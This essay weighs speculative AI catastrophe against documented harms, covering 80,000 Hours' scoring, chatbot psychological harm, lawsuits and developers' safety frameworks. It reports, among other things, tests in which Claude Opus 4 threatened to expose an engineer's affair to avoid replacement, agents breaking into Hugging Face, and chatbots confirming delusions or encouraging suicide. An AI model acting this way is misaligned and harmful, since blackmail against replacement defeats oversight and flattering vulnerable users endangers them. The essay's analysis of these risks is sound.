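Real disagreements about probability can easily be this large. 80,000 Hours reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, while AI experts gave it 3%. If B were extinction from AI, the experts would fund B and the superforecasters would fund A, even if they agreed about everything else.

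The example assumes that increasing a budget by a tenth achieves a tenth of what doubling it would. 80,000 Hours thinks returns probably diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of the budget solves about as much of the problem as the one before. The first $1 million would then do roughly 40% more good on either problem than the example shows, and their ranking would stay the same.

The charity scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times the impact, then adds the scores. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking when the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100, and treats three points or fewer as a close call. By that rule, both results in the example are close calls. Its real scores have differed by much more. In 2016 it rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000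 Hours focus area recommendations*. The charity now says it does not believe the largest gaps its scores produce, because a very high score may be a mistake and the future is so hard to predict.

The result also depends on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. AlgorithmWatch's work on regional candidates might therefore score well, since few people do it and the problem is fairly easy to describe, while "misinformation" as a whole would look crowded and hard to solve. Comparing a carefully chosen AI safety project with "AI bias" in general gives the safety project an advantage before any scoring begins.

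### Who gets the money

80,000 Hours puts spending on AI alignment and control at about $1 billion a year. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and control is the effort to keep them from doing damage if they don't. The charity gives these figures for comparison:

| Problem | Annual spending |
|---|---|
| Climate change | $6–10 billion from philanthropy; about $1.6 trillion from all sources |
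| Worst-case pandemics | probably under $10 billion |
| AI alignment and control | about $1 billion |
| Factory farming | about $400 million from philanthropy |

80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people research alignment and control, and only tens focus directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. A broader count from 2025 found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, but it included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand, about as many as work for the Nature Conservancy.

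These figures suggest that AI safety is neglected compared with conservation or climate change. They don't show that it is neglected compared with AI bias, because the charity gives no total for work on present AI harms. Loi and colleagues argue the opposite, that longtermism receives "outsized resources", but they don't give a total for present harms either. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but the figure comes from a 2023 forum post and they don't say what period it covers, so it can't be compared with a yearly budget. Nor can the $200 million that ten philanthropies announced for present harms in November 2023, for the same reason.

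The total resources devoted to reducing present harms would be hard to define. They might include the work of a discrimination lawyer who takes a case about hiring software, or of a bank that tests its credit model because the law requires it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem deliberately, and allows for everyone else by lowering the problem's solvability score. This is consistent, but it moves a large unknown from the neglectedness score to the solvability score. Alignment presents the same difficulty, since companies also spend money making models follow instructions to satisfy paying customers. Even for climate change, which many organisations track, 80,000 Hours gives $1.6 trillion in its text and $100 billion in its chart. Switching between these figures would change the neglectedness score by more than two points.

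So the claim that either kind of work is underfunded compared with the other still lacks its most basic number.

### Future generations

The formula leaves open whose good counts, and 80,000 Hours includes people not yet born. It asks readers to imagine leaving broken glass in a forest, where a child later steps on it. Leaving the glass seems just as wrong if the child comes along in 100 years. The charity argues that future people therefore matter, and that there could be a huge number of them. Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and at one generation per century, 100 million years would bring 1 million generations. None of these people can vote or buy anything today, so governments and markets neglect them.

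Counting future people changes how bad extinction looks compared with other disasters. A nuclear war that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and one that killed everybody would cause 8 billion. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if future people count too, because civilisation might recover from the first.

If each of those million generations had 8 billion people, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million people alive today and 80 trillion of their descendants. A reduction a million times smaller would still save 80 million lives. Loi and colleagues object that no present harm can compete with figures like these. They conclude that the two sides can't have a real dialogue, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

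How far this objection applies depends on how longtermism is defined. 80,000 Hours defines it as the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority, which leaves room for other priorities. Loi and colleagues define it as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of academic papers on existential risk, go further and describe longtermists as valuing possible future lives above present ones. Many longtermists would reject that description, since they can value each life equally and still conclude that the future matters more because it contains more people.

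80,000 Hours also doesn't put trillions of lives into its scoring table, which gives a one-point cut in extinction risk the same score as saving 1 billion years of healthy life every year, and ten times the score of curing cancer. The charity says these exchange rates are extremely uncertain and reflect its own judgement. It has therefore limited how far the future can outweigh the present, but doesn't fully explain why it set the limit there.

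Loi and colleagues' second objection is that the numbers give a false impression of precision. They write that expected-value calculations ideally use frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips, whereas the probability of AGI comes from asking experts what they believe. They overstate the contrast, because decision theorists have also used personal degrees of belief in such calculations since the 1950s. But the practical worry is sound, because multiplying 80 trillion lives by a guess also multiplies any error in the guess.

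They also suspect that longtermists pay too little attention to disasters with complicated causes. For instance, human rights violations might weaken a democracy, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they concede that their claim of bias needs empirical research. If they are right, longtermists should take a strong interest in AlgorithmWatch's work.

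Their deepest disagreement with the charity is about rights. On their view, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and a formula that adds up welfare cannot include that rule. Under the rule, a government that runs a discriminatory benefits system should clearly stop, whatever else it could do with the money. The rule is less helpful to a charity choosing between two problems that it did not cause, because a catastrophe that kills people also violates their right to life. One of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed uses that right as a basis for long-term AI safety.

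Some philosophers also deny that preventing a person from being born harms anyone. In their view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people who die, and the absence of later generations makes it little or no worse.

### Putting AI first without counting future generations

Someone who gives no weight to unborn people can still rank loss of control first if it may happen soon, because most of the victims of a catastrophe in 2035 would be alive today. The case for preventing a catastrophe in 2200 does depend on future generations, since it would kill only people who have not been born yet. 80,000 Hours thinks AGI could arrive by 2030. It describes Neel Nanda, who as an undergraduate was sceptical of longtermism but decided that AGI endangered people alive today. He now leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally.

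80,000 Hours calculates that cutting the risk of human extinction by 1% would be worth about 80 million lives, even if only people alive today count. The 1% must mean one percentage point, for example from 5% to 4%, because a relative cut of 1%, from 5% to 4.95%, would save 4 million lives on average.

80,000 Hours cites global health charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. At that price, $1 billion would save about 333,000 children, if the charities could spend that much equally well. To save as many people on average, $1 billion spent on preventing extinction would have to cut the risk by about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 24,000.

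Since $1 billion is roughly a year's spending on alignment and control, the comparison depends on solvability. An extra year's spending would need to remove about 1/700 of the risk if the risk is 3%, or about 1/90 if it is 0.38%. These are fairly modest requirements, and they support the charity's ranking better than the trillions of future lives do. But nobody has measured what $1 billion of safety research achieves. Some of it may achieve nothing, and some may make AI more useful and so speed up its development. The charity says that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than progress on global health, and that people disagree radically about what needs to be done.

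### Ranking by strength of evidence

AlgorithmWatch avoids this difficulty by starting with documented harms. An auditor who finds that a hiring tool rejects too many women can identify who is responsible, ask the employer to change the tool, and then check whether the rejections fall, none of which is possible with a system that nobody has built.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, turns this preference into an explicit hierarchy. The paper, a preprint that appeared in December 2025, sorts risks by the state of the evidence and by tractability:

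| Risk | Evidence | Timing | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | documented | immediate | high |
| Amplified bias | measured | immediate | medium |
| Concentration of power | quantified | ongoing | low |
| Misaligned superintelligence | hypothetical | 5–10 years or more | near zero |
| AI that repeatedly improves itself | unobserved | unknown | currently intractable |

El Louadi calls the first three risks observable and the last two speculative, and argues that governments should concentrate on the observable ones. He writes that governments can't design rules for a threat that doesn't exist yet, and that while they try, large companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. In 80,000 Hours' formula, the ratings in the last column would be decisive, because a solvability of zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the scale.

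Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. El Louadi also writes that alignment problems in current models are highly tractable and that standard techniques have reduced catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude. If those techniques carry over to more capable systems, work on superintelligence is not close to hopeless, but if they don't, their success so far gives little reassurance about those systems.

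The line between observed and speculative is also less clear than the table suggests. El Louadi lists job displacement as a current impact, but the figure given, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast. 80,000 Hours describes tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 90% of cases. The tests were artificial and researchers still debate why the model did it, so they don't show that AI will seize power. But they are some evidence, which a table with only two levels can't represent. The grades that Uuk and colleagues gave to the evidence on loss of control, such as "weakly plausible", handle these cases better.

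El Louadi uses two charts to support the claim that nobody has seen runaway self-improvement. One shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025 with no sudden acceleration. However, he calculated that line from the growth in computing power rather than from test results, and his formula already assumes a smooth relationship between computing power and performance, so the line could hardly have shown AI improving itself. The other chart shows research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. It may be true that nobody had seen runaway self-improvement by November 2025, but these charts add little evidence for it.

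Bareis and colleagues examine the arguments for existential risk, not the evidence against it. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers. Many of these treat humans and machines as rivals, and some assume that AI will become conscious without explaining how. Probability estimates are very common. One paper suggests that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make their authors look like experts on an unknowable future. They also found that almost no paper discussed the chips, electricity, investment and politics on which AI depends.

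80,000 Hours does better on this useful list of checks than many of the reviewed papers. The charity says that AI would not have to be conscious to take control, and that shortages of computing power, energy and data could slow progress. But Bareis and colleagues would object to its reliance on probability estimates and on an analogy between people and chimpanzees, which depend on us for their survival because we are more intelligent.

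The review can show that an argument rests on unstated assumptions, but not that those assumptions are false. It also left out books and blogs, where much of the case for existential risk appears. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics of that case also seem to publish outside the two databases.

A preference for documented harm, applied consistently, might not favour work on AI at all. Someone who wanted to prevent well-documented deaths at a known cost would probably work on malaria rather than biased hiring software. AlgorithmWatch can reasonably answer that it specialises in AI, but then strength of evidence only partly explains why it works on the harms it does.

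### When the first case may be irreversible

The main objection to ranking by evidence is that some harms leave no chance to learn from the first case. A regulator who waits for proof that a hiring tool discriminates can still protect later applicants, though not the first ones. If an AI system escapes control permanently, the proof comes too late for anyone to act on it. 80,000 Hours adds that institutions are slow even when the evidence is good, noting that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement. It thinks the world should prepare for a rapid transformation by AI even if the chance is only about 10%.

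El Louadi anticipates part of this reply. He argues that after 60 years without runaway self-improvement, people should lower their estimates of a near-term catastrophe. This is correct in principle, but how far they should lower them depends on how likely it was that they would have seen something by now. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance to the claim that AI will one day improve itself without human help. If the claim were true, and there was a 90% chance that the process would have been visible by 2025, then seeing nothing should reduce the estimate to about 1%:

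(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

If there was only a 20% chance of seeing it by 2025, the estimate should fall only to about 8%:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.082

For most of those 60 years, computers were far too weak to redesign themselves, so we can learn very little from their failure to do so. The last few years are much better evidence.

The argument from irreversibility has its own weakness. People can imagine any number of irreversible disasters and can't prepare for them all, so the argument needs some evidence that loss of control is more likely than the others. Early signs can provide that evidence before any disaster happens. If AI systems deceived their testers less often as they became more capable, or stopped improving at long tasks, the case for putting loss of control first would weaken. 80,000 Hours argues that the evidence has been moving the other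 way, as more of the theoretical worries appear in practice. But it calls its focus on AI "a significant bet", and says that factory farming or global health might be better choices if progress stalls or the risks turn out to be lower than it thinks.

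## Psychological harm from chatbots

AI companies have searched large numbers of chatbot conversations for signs of distress, researchers have run a randomised trial with almost 1,000 people, and families have sued over deaths. This ought to make psychological harm from chatbots a strong case for people who, like AlgorithmWatch, rank risks by documented evidence. But we can't rank the harm by size from this evidence, because it doesn't show how many people chatbots have harmed.

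### How a chatbot can harm its user

Chatbots can cause psychological harm in at least four ways. Some users become dependent and struggle to make decisions or get through the day without the chatbot. Some have delusions, such as a belief that the police are stalking them, which the chatbot confirms. Some tell a chatbot they are thinking about suicide, and it encourages the idea or doesn't suggest where to find help. And some spend time with a chatbot that they would otherwise have spent with friends or family.

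Training is part of the cause. Developers have often trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward flattery and agreement over accuracy (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). People also readily take fluent text as a sign of a mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and suggest that it can persist even when users know they are talking to a computer. They add that seeing human qualities in machines can lead people to see humans as machine-like, which comes close to dehumanisation.

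A chatbot that is patient and always available may also do some good. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness, and one that suggests chatbots could help prevent suicide.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of each of three problems while using ChatGPT in a given week. The chatbot had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The last column multiplies OpenAI's percentages by that figure.

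| Sign in conversations, October 2025 | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

For suicidal planning, the calculation is:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

OpenAI calls conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare", while the psychologists cite one million people in distress in their headline. Both fit the same data, because OpenAI is describing the share of users and the psychologists are describing the number.

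The three rows can't be added together, because one person may show several signs. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. These figures cover a single week, so the total for a year would be much higher if different people show these signs each week.

Detection errors matter more when a problem is rare, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 700 of every 1 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the reported share would be more than twice the true one. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's error rates in the announcement.

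OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about mental health emergencies and suicide, and about 80% fewer in those involving emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The evidence for the improvement therefore isn't limited to automated scores, although OpenAI organised the comparison.

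But a percentage reduction doesn't show how many people still get a poor response. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had received one before the update, a 65% reduction would leave 42,000 a week; if one in 1,000 had, it would leave 420. OpenAI published compliance rates for deliberately difficult tests, such as 91% for suicide and self-harm, but warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use.

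### Signs of distorted judgement in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements with the chatbot's, or let it make personal decisions for them.

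The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. In some of these, Claude answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Most users in such conversations sought agreement and built on each answer, so the beliefs tended to grow as the conversation went on.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual, not just potential, harm: that users had adopted a false belief or acted on bad advice. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users apparently ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a romantic message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

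Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a decision may never tell the chatbot. Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. But a transcript can't prove that a user did what they described, or that they didn't already hold the belief.

Comparing the AI classifier's ratings with a human's also provides little evidence that the 0.076% figure is accurate. The two ratings were within one level of each other more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A conversation that the classifier rated severe and a person rated moderate would therefore count as a success.

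That figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania, but it is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's is a share of people. The average also depends on what people use a chatbot for. Conversations on software made up about 40% of Claude's use, and under 1% of them had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. An app that people use mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate than Claude.

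Two further results suggest the problem may not disappear by itself. Among conversations that users chose to give feedback on, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average. The increase may only reflect a change in who gives feedback, but the higher ratings should concern any company that trains its models on users' approval.

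### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran an experiment to test whether chatbots make people lonelier, which counting troubled conversations can't show. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

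On average, participants ended the four weeks very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays or the season.

Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, as it may with companion apps.

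Random assignment gives better evidence about the effects of the chatbot's design. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though these advantages shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. The voices also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting these comparisons for time spent can bring back some of the bias that random assignment removes.

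The trial was also far too small to detect rare emergencies. At OpenAI's weekly rate, fewer than one of the 981 participants would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Average use was just over five minutes a day, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial probably included few of the people clinicians worry about most. The results neither confirm nor rule out severe harm to a small minority.

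### Why these figures do not count harm

People experienced psychosis, suicidal thoughts and loneliness long before chatbots existed. To know how many cases a chatbot causes, we need to compare its users with what would have happened to the same people without it:

extra cases = (share of users with the problem − share who would have had it anyway) × number of users

Even if OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning is exactly right, it doesn't show whether ChatGPT does harm or good overall, because we don't know what share of users would have been planning suicide without it. ChatGPT would be responsible for 80,000 extra cases in a week if that share were 0.14%, but would have prevented 80,000 if it were 0.16%.

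General population surveys can't easily supply the missing share. They measure how many people have suicidal thoughts, whereas OpenAI counts only those who reveal them to ChatGPT. Users also choose when to open the app, and someone in crisis at night may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. This selection would raise the rate of distress among users even if every response were excellent. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations, but these people may have been in crisis before the conversation began.

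Even if the users in crisis were already in crisis when they turned to a chatbot, it could still harm them. A bad answer could do more damage to them than to anyone else, and a company that knows such people use its product has a reason to prepare for them, whatever caused the crisis.

Even a reliable estimate of chatbots' effect on suicide across all users would not show whether a chatbot caused a particular death. If chatbots raised the number of suicides among their users from 100 to 120, nobody could tell from the statistics which 20 deaths were the extra ones. Courts can also examine what the chatbot wrote to the person who died, which the statistics leave out.

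### The lawsuits

In February 2026 a San Francisco court joined twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), and neither that order nor the February one decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. The San Francisco Focal, a local news site, reports that the number of cases had grown to 33 by 1 December (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

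One of the best-known suits concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and blames his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

Two of the newer lawsuits show how hard it is to establish a cause. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, 23 days after he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claims that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism over three months. They also say that police investigators named his philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. If the family's account is accurate, a prior illness can't easily explain his death. Law360's *Calif.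 Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions. In his case, a court would have to separate the chatbot's effect from the course of his illness.

The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states might be able to prove that OpenAI misled people without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. They also cite the company's admissions about AI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. The lawsuits therefore cover both vulnerable teenagers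 and systems that act against their developers' intentions.

Another group of cases concerns violence against other people. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then herself. OpenAI acknowledges that it had closed her account in June 2025 over violent content and did not tell the police, because it thought the case did not meet its threshold of "imminent and credible" risk. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI, who include victims' families and the government of British Columbia, allege that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal judge in November to dismiss all 41 suits. OpenAI argues that free-speech law protects chatbot conversations, that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that none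 of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

On 3 December the judge ordered most of the conversations into the public record, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The order did not address responsibility. OpenAI has also asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as Mathur-Ashton reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

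### Should these harms come first?

On one reading of this evidence, psychological harm ranks ahead of more speculative risks. The people at risk are identifiable, and many are children or seriously ill. Parents can show what a chatbot wrote to their child, while permanent loss of control has no known victims yet. On this view, it would be strange to ask these families to wait while researchers study a disaster that may never happen.

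On another reading, the harm is serious but bounded and correctable. Each death is irreversible, but a company can change its product before the next user is harmed. For example, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's plans to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently. In February 2026, OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, which critics considered too agreeable, from its consumer app.

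The history of GPT-4o is also a reason for doubt. OpenAI knew by October 2025 that clinicians found fewer undesired responses from GPT-5, yet it kept GPT-4o available for more than three months afterward, although it redirected some sensitive conversations. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died one day before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Her parents allege that the model planned how she would stop taking her medication. Their claim is unproven and concerns medical advice rather than mental health. Still, the dates show that a company may be slow to use a correction it already has. If users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, the company may also lose customers by making the correction.

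Psychological harm would have to be very large to rank first by expected deaths alone. If chatbots caused 1,000 extra deaths a year, their toll over five years would equal the expected toll of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that killed 1 million people. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over a similar period, though that included purely financial disasters. If only a tenth of that probability were for a catastrophe that killed 1 million people, chatbots would have to cause 4,300 extra deaths a year to match it. Using the much lower forecasts from tournaments could reverse the ranking, and neither calculation counts loneliness or broken relationships.

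The claim that the harm is correctable can also support the first reading. If a modest change to a chatbot prevents deaths, an extra safety researcher or inspector might achieve more by working on psychological harm than on loss of control. That depends on whether the company would have made the change without them. OpenAI has added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, and public pressure may have contributed.

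### What data would help

The most useful study would compare similar people with and without access to a chatbot, but it would have to be very large. If one person in 1,000 has a psychiatric emergency in a year and chatbots raise that rate by a fifth, a trial would need more than 400,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could get closer to that number by linking chatbot use to hospital records, with users' consent, and checking whether emergencies became more common after people started using a chatbot.

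Companies could provide a cheaper test by releasing a new safeguard to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else. Outside researchers could then compare outcomes in the two groups. It would be unethical to withhold a safeguard that a company already knew would save lives, but companies often release features gradually anyway.

Independent auditors could also measure how often real users in crisis receive a dangerous response, using the same method for each new model. If the rate fell and stayed low, that would support the view that companies can correct the problem. If it rose again whenever a company released a more engaging model, that would strengthen the case for putting these harms first. Researchers would need to follow users for years, since a 28-day trial is too short to show whether people who give up their friends for a chatbot eventually reconnect with them.

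## Which risks developers and regulators choose to track

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rules for its most capable systems, has a short list of dangers for which OpenAI has promised to hold back a new model until it has adequate safeguards. Emotional dependence is not on the list, though OpenAI measures signs of it in users' conversations. Google DeepMind and the European Union (EU) have their own lists. Listed risks get regular tests by specialists and can delay a release, so choosing which risks to list is a way of ranking them, even if the entries are in no particular order.

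### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI wrote the framework to prevent "severe harm", by which it means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks an ability of AI models only if the risk passes five tests:

1. Plausible: there is a possible chain of causes from advanced AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests of a model's abilities that closely follow the potential for that harm.
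3. Severe: the harm could reach the level defined above.
4. Net new: people could not have brought about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale or cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

These tests leave out several common criteria for ranking risks. OpenAI requires a possible route to severe harm but sets no minimum probability. It also doesn't consider how many people a risk already hurts or whether they were badly off to begin with.

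OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research and may make itself more capable. Cyberattack became a less theoretical worry in 2026, when the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model reaches "High" for biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

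OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, but the company's leaders make the decision and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

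In the framework, OpenAI doesn't apply the five tests to emotional dependence, but its definitions are clear enough to try:

| Test | Help with a biological weapon | Emotional dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. A model could guide a novice through the work. | Yes. A dependent user might follow dangerous advice or avoid people who could help. |
| Measurable | Yes. OpenAI tests five stages, from the idea to the release. | Doubtful. Researchers can measure dependence, but it may reflect months of use more than a model's abilities. |
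| Severe | Yes. A new pathogen could kill millions. | Possibly, across a very large number of users. |
| Net new | Yes. The novice had no comparable help in 2021. | Doubtful. Companion apps existed by then, but had fewer users. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. Nobody can recall a pathogen that is spreading. | No. Dependence develops gradually, and the company can change the chatbot. |

Emotional dependence most clearly fails the fifth test. It could pass the severity test, because 2,000 people would die if it led to the death of one in 400,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. But they would die at different times, and OpenAI could change its product after the first deaths.

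Every suicide is irremediable for the person who dies, but OpenAI's fifth test presumably concerns the outcome as a whole, since otherwise almost any product that can kill would pass it. A better objection to the test is that it depends on whether a remedy is feasible, even if no one uses it, and OpenAI was slow to withdraw GPT-4o.

Discrimination would probably fail the "net new" test, since employers already used biased hiring software before 2021. But OpenAI counts a large enough increase in scale as new, so discrimination by a single model that thousands of employers relied on might pass. It might still fail the fifth test, because an employer can usually stop using a biased tool.

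### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

In an earlier version of the framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 it removed persuasion, writing that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It referred to its definition of severe harm but didn't specify which of the five criteria the risks failed to meet. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

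OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its rules for model behavior address political manipulation. Its staff investigate influence operations, such as the use of ChatGPT to spread propaganda. The company also supports technical standards and state laws that help people trace where media came from.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks. No threshold in the framework would require OpenAI to delay releasing a future model because it was far more persuasive than any person, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI stopped working on persuasion.

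Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have to prepare a safety case, a detailed argument that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

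Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated that April, still calls the manipulation level "exploratory". The company recommends the same protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that gives serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It decided against costlier protection partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI uses the speed of harm to decide whether to track a risk, whereas Google DeepMind uses it here to decide how much protection a tracked risk needs.

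The April update also added lower thresholds to catch significant but less extreme risks sooner. Google DeepMind set these for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation.

Setting a threshold for manipulation requires a good enough way to measure it. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers record participants' views on a subject, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. The researchers then measure how much participants' attitudes and behaviour have changed. Such an experiment can show that one model is more manipulative than another, but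 it can't easily show how many votes or savings accounts a real campaign would affect.

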